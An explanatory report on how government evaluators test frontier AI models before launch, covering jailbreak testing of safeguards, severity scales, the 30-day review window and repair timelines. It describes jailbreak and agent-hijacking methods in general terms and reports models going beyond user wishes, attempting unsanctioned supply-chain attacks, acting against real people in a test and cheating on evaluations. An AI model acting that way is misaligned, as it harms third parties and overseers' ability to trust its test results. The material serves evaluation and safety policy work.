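# What happens when a government evaluator finds a problem days before an AI model launch

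## How governments test AI models before release

AI companies often let a government body test a powerful new model before release. The testers look for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent people from using those abilities. The main testing bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Both work by agreement with the companies. The situation is difficult when testers report a problem after the company has set its launch date, perhaps with only days to go. No US federal or British statute settles whether the company must wait, who decides whether the problem has been fixed, or who must be told.

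### What the testers look for

A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal break in. Developers therefore add safeguards to keep users from accessing dangerous abilities. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. A jailbreak is a way of getting past those safeguards, such as presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, while a "narrow" one unlocks only a specific task.

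An evaluator needs to measure how capable the model is without safeguards and how much work it takes to get past the safeguards the developer has added. Seeing the model refuse a dangerous request tells the evaluator very little about either. In April 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested publicly available models and found their safeguards vulnerable to "even basic" jailbreaks, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Those models are long out of date, but evaluators still have the same reason to try to break the safeguards and not just count refusals.

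AISI uses several methods because no single test is enough. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, describes automated benchmarks that put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of its abilities. Experts on a particular threat then probe the model in realistic scenarios, a method called red-teaming. The institute also measures "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone, through studies similar to randomised trials in which novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI.

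Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, recently developed a benchmark called DualChem with the US government's CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale ran roughly 30 leading models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. When a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it still answered in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn a widely distributed test and then do well on it for the wrong reasons.

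These numbers are informative, but they don't include a pass mark. Someone still has to decide how much chemistry help is too much, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions. Neither of the two evaluators has the authority to enforce that decision for a particular launch.

### CAISI and AISI

CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, which is part of the Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It had been renamed CAISI by June 2025, and NIST's leaflet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists it under that name. SSTI, a non-profit that follows US science and technology policy, reported that the unit's priorities changed with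 the name, making it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. The testing agreements of May 2026 use the name CAISI. In autumn 2026 the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and works to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. NIST lists no power to demand a model, order changes to it or delay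 its release.

The unit is also short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Two former officials say that CAISI's staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

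AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it around the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. By the spring of 2024, it had tested one frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability) before deployment. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, and the companies that worked with it included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its tests, like CAISI's, cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse. They also cover a model's ability to act on its own, the strength of its safeguards and its effects on society.

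Ilott and Leung write that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". They add, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." A developer therefore cannot cite AISI testing that found no problems as official clearance. Because AISI does not pass models, it also has no formal way to fail one when it finds a problem, but it can report the problem.

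On AISI's first anniversary, the British government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung thought critical for giving it the "power and independence" it needed. But in June 2026, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still described AISI's testing as "currently voluntary" in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, although they judged the British government's role more institutionalised than the American one.

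### The testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

The American agreements began on August 29, 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

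On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the same announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agency said that it had renegotiated its previously announced partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the terms that had changed. The announcement does give a fair picture of the access involved:

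- CAISI can evaluate models before the public has them, and can go on assessing them after release.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.
- Testing can take place in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government can join in. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

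Evaluators test versions without safeguards because, when a model refuses to write an attack program, they cannot tell whether it is unwilling or unable. These tests show what the model could do if every safeguard failed. To learn whether members of the public could get the same help, someone has to attack the safeguards that will actually ship, and nobody can do that until the developer has built them. This pushes an important part of the testing towards the launch date, however early the evaluator first sees the model.

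By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. The total may include more than pre-launch tests, because NIST gave it directly after a sentence about testing before release, assessment after release and "other research". It also doesn't show how many evaluations found a problem, or what the developers did next. NIST says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

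### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which added a second way for the government to see a model early. The order is mostly about cyber defence, but Section 3 covers the release of new models. There, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things.

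The agencies had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, in consultation with several other officials. The head of NIST is not one of them, though NIST has a consulting role in the wider work under Section 3. Since the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, it would not capture a model with alarming biology abilities but mediocre hacking abilities, though the government could still test such a model under CAISI's own agreements.

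The term has no public definition. This matters because the label determines which models the government asks participating developers to share, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria, although they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

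The agencies' other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

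The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), but it had not published the document by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CAISI's role in the framework is therefore uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the reviews because it has so much of the government's technical expertise.

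Section 3 of the June order ends with a provision that nothing in it should be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as the basis for a licence, but they keep the powers they hold under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that the law already grants to executive departments. The order does not let anyone block a developer's launch, but the government may still be able to do so by other means.

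### What "voluntary" covers

A voluntary regime here means one in which no law requires the developer to submit a model for testing or to act on the result. A company could decline testing altogether, or it could take part, receive a worrying finding and launch on schedule anyway. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose models, with significant penalties for breaking them.

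Levi and colleagues note that the June order provides for no penalties for staying out, but they think a company that declines could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expect that if most of the industry joins, the framework could become a standard that others feel obliged to meet. Davis Wright Tremaine ask whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions from developers. All three firms were writing about the order before the framework existed, so these are informed guesses about how officials and companies would behave. They seem plausible, given how much business the larger developers hope to do with the government.

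The White House has since added a similar promise, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. It calls for stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". He continued to oppose federal legislation on the subject, and Congress was deadlocked over it.

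### From first access to launch

Neither NIST's announcements nor the June order contains a full timetable for a pre-release test, but together they imply a fairly clear order of events.

The developer first gives the evaluator access to a version of the model, often one with its safeguards reduced or removed. The evaluator measures what this version can do, first with question sets and then by having experts work through longer tasks with it. If the model is strong at hacking, the developer may also ask whether it is a covered frontier model, which the NSA's director decides. Meanwhile, the developer builds and tunes the safeguards for the public version. Once those are ready, the evaluator can try to break them.

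A finding is a result that the evaluator reports to the developer as a possible reason for concern. Ideally, the developer then fixes the problem and the evaluator attacks the fixed version, because a filter that stops the original jailbreak may well miss a reworded one. This can take more than one round.

A covered model next goes through a limited release to a small set of approved users, before or instead of release to the general public. As Levi and colleagues read the order, a model is first designated, then made available to the government, then to trusted partners, and only later to everyone else. A model that is not covered can go straight to the public. At launch, the developer normally publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. AISI cannot publish all of its own results, since they often contain sensitive material.

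When an evaluator finds a problem after the launch date is set, there may be too little time to fix it and test the fix. Results about a model's raw ability can come early, while the developer still has time to strengthen the safeguards. Late problems are more likely to be jailbreaks of the finished safeguards, because those are ready for testing last. If time runs out, testing can continue after launch, since CAISI's agreements also provide for assessment after release. But by then the public is using the model, and the developer must decide whether to restrict or withdraw it.

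## What counts as a problem, and how serious it is

An evaluator may report that a model has a dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weak, that it behaves badly, or that the product around it has an ordinary security flaw. The type of problem matters a lot when the launch is days away, because a developer can fix some types much faster than others.

### Four kinds of finding

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The developer can't remove that ability in a few days, because it comes largely from the model's general programming skill, which customers want. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can stop a model from learning a dangerous skill. But that has to happen during training, and AISI is unsure how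 well it works. Once the model is finished, the developer's practical options are to strengthen the safeguards or let fewer people use it.

Weak safeguards are often quicker to fix. Many developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests or answers, and they can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. After Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

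Bad behaviour by the model is a different problem, because there may be no malicious user to block. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. More worryingly, the UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The institute had also disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests, and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. A developer can limit what the model has access to and monitor its actions. It can also train the model further, but then someone has to check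 that the model hasn't just learned to behave well on the test.

Finally, the product may have an ordinary security flaw, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's conversations. Engineers can patch this as they would in any other software, without changing the model's abilities.

### Why "a jailbreak was found" tells you little

By late 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so finding another one isn't very informative. It is more useful to know how much work it took.

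The UK AI Security Institute compares two models released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that unlocked answers about biological misuse. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and had to use a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

These numbers come from one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking and with what tools. In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack method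 that works against the best-defended systems.

The 2026 results are mostly about cyberattacks, so they don't simply continue the biology series:

- AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported.
- For Fable 5, it had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank.
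- For GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. Penligent, a security company, draws this from OpenAI's system card, and adds that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks while AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures how much a jailbreak costs instead of how long it takes. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, below an estimated $14,000. AISI had already broken GPT-5.6 by then, so this result shows only that FAR.AI's own attacks failed. Still, a hundredfold difference in cost matters, and the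 statement "testers jailbroke the model" doesn't convey it.

### Anthropic's proposal for scoring severity

On June 30, 2026, the day the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a way to grade jailbreaks. It argued that there was no agreed standard for when governments should act on a jailbreak or which ones developers should fix first.

Anthropic starts from how far a jailbreak gets. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak only gets the user into that margin. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do only one thing with them, and universal ones as the most serious. The proposal then scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

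1. Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
2. Breadth: for how many different offensive tasks does the same technique work?
3. Ease of weaponization: how much skilled prompting and retrying does an attacker need before the technique yields a working attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily could someone get hold of the technique?

Within days Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

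Otherwise the calculated level is a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no fix in sight, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known problem. They might also raise it if the model reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even when the jailbreak is narrow, because a single tool for breaking into that software could do more damage than mediocre help with 50 tasks.

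Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing are helping to draft the scale. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving trusted organisations access to its strongest cyber models. Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft, and there is no public sign that CAISI, AISI or another developer has adopted it for grading findings.

Anthropic's list also has competitors. CNAS had proposed four criteria a few days earlier: universality, depth, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's list, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also as an AI agent carries out a long task. This matters because serious cyberattacks usually take many steps. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing AIVSS, a system for scoring all kinds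 of AI vulnerabilities.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's criteria a solid foundation but makes two criticisms. First, the criteria leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to, although a customer service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's servers pose very different risks. Second, a scale maintained by the companies whose models it grades will have trouble with credibility. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and wants the work to move there, but the second criticism seems right regardless, because a developer facing a late finding has a reason to prefer a low score.

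### Scoring two invented findings

Even people with no stake in the launch could disagree about how serious a problem is. Suppose an evaluator reports two jailbreaks of the same new model, and only the evaluator and the developer know about them. The narrow one gets the model to find an unknown flaw in a popular file-compression program and write code to exploit it, but works for nothing else. The universal one, which took an expert six hours to develop, gets the model to help with malware, break-ins and many other offensive cyber tasks.

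Two careful assessors, Asha and Ben, score both findings. For simplicity, suppose that each criterion runs from 0 to 4.

| Criterion | Narrow, Asha | Narrow, Ben | Universal, Asha | Universal, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Breadth | not scored | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | not scored | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | not scored | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

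Asha and Ben disagree about the narrow finding only because they assess capability gain differently. Asha gave an older model the relevant part of the program's code, and it found the same flaw, so she concludes that the jailbreak adds nothing. Ben objects that an attacker wouldn't have known which part to look at. When he gave the older model the entire program, it found nothing. Ben could also raise his score under the exception for critical flaws in widely used software, while Asha would file the finding as information only.

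Asha and Ben agree that the universal jailbreak is worse than the capability gain, but disagree about how much worse. Asha considers the capability gain less serious because many of the model's answers were wrong and only an expert could tell which ones to use. Anthropic's draft supports her. Ben thinks that an expert could sort through the answers quickly and would still save weeks of work.

Asha and Ben also read the discoverability rule differently. The draft gives a 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Asha gives a 0 because the evaluator has told nobody else. Ben points out that if one expert found it in six hours, another probably will too. Government evaluators normally report to the developer in private, so on Asha's reading nearly every finding made before launch would score 0 for discoverability, however easy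 it was to make. Ben's reading is more useful for deciding about a launch, since millions of people could start looking for the same technique the day after launch.

### Harm compared with what?

Asha and Ben disagreed most about the baseline. Anthropic measures capability gain against tools that people can already get, including other AI models. It used this argument for Fable 5, reporting that several less capable models could find the same software flaws as in the Amazon report. Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that uncovered Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

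The alternative is to compare the model with having no AI at all. AISI did this in a study where people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible protocol than those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a new model helps novices exactly as much as the models already on sale, it is a serious concern when compared with the internet alone, even though its capability gain on Anthropic's scale is zero.

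For a decision about one launch, it makes sense to compare the model with existing ones, because holding it back does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Existing models have safeguards too, so for a fair comparison an assessor should count the help attackers can get from them, not the help available to a researcher with special access.

But each launch raises the baseline for the next. If five models in a row each made attackers 20% faster than the one before, no single launch would look alarming, but attackers would end up about 2.5 times as fast as they were at the start. A developer's own earlier releases also count towards the baseline, so releasing a model with one problem could make the company's next problem count as less severe.

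The baseline also moves when nobody launches a better model, because openly downloadable models catch up. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. A finding that is severe today may be unremarkable in half a year. Acting on it is still useful, since defenders can use those months to fix their systems. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the similar point about fixed thresholds that an advanced ability today may be commonplace defensive practice later.

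An evaluator could avoid much of this argument by reporting how the new model compares both with existing models and with no AI. The first comparison is relevant to whether to delay the launch, and the second shows how much AI models as a whole have changed the risk.

### Company thresholds

Developers also have their own scales, which mostly grade a model's abilities rather than its jailbreaks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies describing how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, "High" and "Critical".

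OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It did not rate Sol as Critical in cybersecurity because, in tests with the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack on its own (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026).

OpenAI can release a model that it rates Critical. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI (2026) released it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Because of the rating, OpenAI isolated its internal work on Astra more strictly, monitored everything the model did there, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. It also planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first and give more defenders access later.

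If a government evaluator shows that a model can do more than the developer thought, the developer may have assigned it the wrong level. AISI tests models against companies' own thresholds. A jailbreak doesn't change the level, but it undermines the developer's claim that its safeguards are good enough for a model at that level. OpenAI made such a claim for GPT-5.6.

Governments can act before a model reaches a company's threshold. GPT-5.6 was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, but OpenAI first released it only to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. OpenAI acknowledged that thresholds based on benchmarks "cannot capture every way a model may be used". The government's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it is stricter than OpenAI's.

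### False alarms and missed problems

A finding can also be a false alarm. This can happen when an evaluator counts every answer that the model should have refused, because some of those answers may contain useless instructions. AISI warns that its own figures on how often models comply don't measure whether the information was accurate. Overreacting to a finding can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI admits that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, get in the way of some of them.

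The way an evaluator asks a question can greatly change the result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran about 60,000 scored tests on six leading models. Switching otherwise identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras attributes this to the measurement, since the two formats also used different scoring methods. In another check, using a simple keyword search to detect refusals would have changed four out of five results, sometimes reversing them. These tests covered problems such as bias and flattery, so the errors may be larger or smaller for weapons and hacking. Still, they are a good reason not to base a launch decision on a single average score, which Gringras also advises against.

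Tests of dangerous abilities may be more likely to miss an ability than to exaggerate one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI has also found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power. The developer may also still be improving the model. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, AISI received a newer version, which did better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks for practising attacks.

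Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look like a better hacker than it is, although the cheating could itself count as bad behaviour. Sometimes a test is inconclusive. AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem in the version it had.

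The developer can usually confirm a jailbreak by repeating the attack. Abilities and bad behaviour are harder to confirm, particularly if they appear in only a few runs out of a hundred. To check such a finding quickly, the developer needs to know exactly which version the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the evaluator made and how an older model performed under the same conditions.

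## How much time a late finding leaves for a fix

A developer can sometimes fix a problem in a day. Checking the fix can take longer, particularly for a jailbreak, because someone has to try to break the new safeguards. How much of this work can be done before launch depends on when the evaluator got the model, when it found the problem and whether the developer is willing to delay the launch.

### The 30-day window

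The White House order of June 2, 2026 lets US officials test covered frontier models, those with the strongest cyber abilities, if the developer agrees. Officials get at most 30 days with a model before its planned release to trusted partners. A developer that hands over its model only ten days before the partners get it still complies with the order.

The window closes when the partners get the model, usually before the public does. The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the wait for public release can therefore be longer than 30 days. The order sets no length for the partner stage.

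Suppose a developer gives officials access on September 1 and plans to release the model to trusted partners on October 1 and to everyone on October 15. If officials report a jailbreak on September 28, the developer has three days to fix it before the partners get the model, but 17 days before the public does. A few dozen vetted organisations are much less likely to misuse a jailbreak than millions of strangers, so it may be reasonable to finish the fix during the partner stage.

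OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.6, before the framework existed. It had planned an open launch for June 26 but began with a limited preview at the US government's request, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the preview, which gave it 13 more days to find and fix jailbreaks before the public launch on July 9.

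An earlier draft of the order had a much longer window of up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but cancelled the event, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead in AI. PBS suggests a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. None of these accounts mentions an estimate of how long testing takes, so 30 days looks more like a political compromise than a technical judgement.

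A late finding may leave too little time for a fix. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review might not last long enough to identify the risks, and fixing them would take more time. But Hayes and colleagues note that if the new model fixes a security flaw in the current one, a 30-day hold leaves customers with that flaw for another month.

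### Whether a finding stops the clock

The order doesn't pause or extend the 30 days if officials find a problem. The section on new models doesn't mention findings, repairs or retests, and it sets no deadline for officials to report a finding. They could report a serious jailbreak on day 29, and the developer could release the model to its partners on day 31 as planned. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access, so the developer could also delay the release to fix the problem.

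The framework that carries out the order may contain a rule for repairs that run past day 30. But the administration had not released the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on the legal website Lawfare. The public therefore doesn't know what happens in that case, though participating companies may.

For a model that isn't covered, such as one that is weak at hacking but strong in biology, the developer decides how much time to allow for a fix.

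An evaluator that gets a full 30 days with a model may spend some or all of them testing an unfinished version. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, examined two early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, about two weeks before the launch. According to OpenAI's system card, those versions differed slightly from the released one, and SecureBio planned to run its tests again. An evaluator that starts early has more time, but some of its results may be out of date by launch day.

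### The steps of a repair

OpenAI describes its procedure for GPT-5.6 as reproducing a problem, mitigating it and retesting. A careful repair also requires the developer to judge how serious the problem is and check that the fix doesn't cause new ones.

To fix a jailbreak, the developer's engineers need to reproduce it on their own copy of the system and understand why the safeguards let it through. OpenAI made this easier for GPT-5.6 by giving AISI its safety monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of the monitor's policy and live information about how the classifiers labelled each message. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a summary of earlier work by AISI and CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, the lawyer Whittaker reports that this kind of access led to faster repairs as well as more sophisticated attacks.

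The engineers then judge how much an attacker could do with the jailbreak, since some jailbreaks confuse the model so badly that its answers become useless. OpenAI checks whether an attack works on several different requests, then tries it on longer tasks, such as those in the CyberGym benchmark. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search barely affected the model's abilities. With the blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

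The third step is to change the safeguards, and the time this takes depends on which one the developer changes. GPT-5.6 has several:

- OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests.
- In Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, classifiers watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second system checks it.
- A separate AI system reads suspicious conversations and blocks the dangerous answers.
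- Staff and automated systems look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can restrict or ban.

OpenAI has to train separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, so retraining Sol's classifier doesn't automatically protect Terra.

A fix can also have side effects. A filter that stops a jailbreak may also stop a hospital's security team from testing its own network. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked a group of advisers where its safeguards might get in the way of legitimate defensive work. GPT-5.6 shows how hard it is to reduce unnecessary refusals and improve safety at the same time. In OpenAI's tests of how the model itself handles biology questions, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on handling the most dangerous requests safely, at 94.3% compared with 95.8%.

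When time is short, the developer can block too much at first and loosen the filter later. OpenAI started conservatively with GPT-5.6 and let users whose requests were blocked try again with a less capable model. This annoys customers, but the developer can finish adjusting the filter after launch without leaving a known vulnerability open.

The last step is to retest, either by repeating the original attack or by having skilled people look for new ones, including variations on the original. OpenAI repeated the automated jailbreak described above, which succeeded on 10% of the tasks with an early version of the safeguards and on none after further changes. That is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this attack. Looking for new attacks takes much longer, but it is the better guide to what will happen when the public gets the model.

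Some problems don't fit this sequence well. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. When the problem is the model's own behaviour, the developer can't rely on a new filter for harmful requests to fix it.

### ChatGPT Agent: fixed within a day

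The quickest repair on record was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. In 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in it that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take remote control for the length of a session and impersonate the user.

CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. Whittaker reports that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

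The fix was probably this fast because part of the attack relied on conventional flaws. A multi-step attack fails if engineers block any essential step, and software companies have long experience of patching conventional flaws quickly. Whittaker doesn't say whether CAISI found the problem before or after the product's launch, so the case is better evidence of how fast OpenAI can patch a flaw than of how it behaves when a launch is days away.

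Checking this kind of fix can be quick too. If the attack works half the time and attempts are independent, an unpatched system would resist five in a row only about 3% of the time. If five attempts fail after the patch, that is fairly strong evidence that the patch stopped the original attack, though a different attack might still work.

Safeguards against misuse took more work to fix. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent over repeated rounds of testing. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. AISI and CAISI also attacked successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and some of their findings led Anthropic to change the system's design. A developer that learns of a design problem three days before launch is unlikely to have time to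 fix it properly.

### GPT-5.5: a fix that AISI couldn't check

In the spring of 2026, AISI developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. It got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of what OpenAI's system card calls a "configuration issue in the version provided".

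OpenAI's wording suggests that the copy it gave AISI was set up wrongly, although The Decoder places the issue in the deployed version. The system card and the news reports of AISI's own account, including Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, don't explain what the issue was, when anyone noticed it, or whether OpenAI considered delaying the launch until AISI had a working copy. Engineers could probably correct a wrong setting in hours, but that is a guess.

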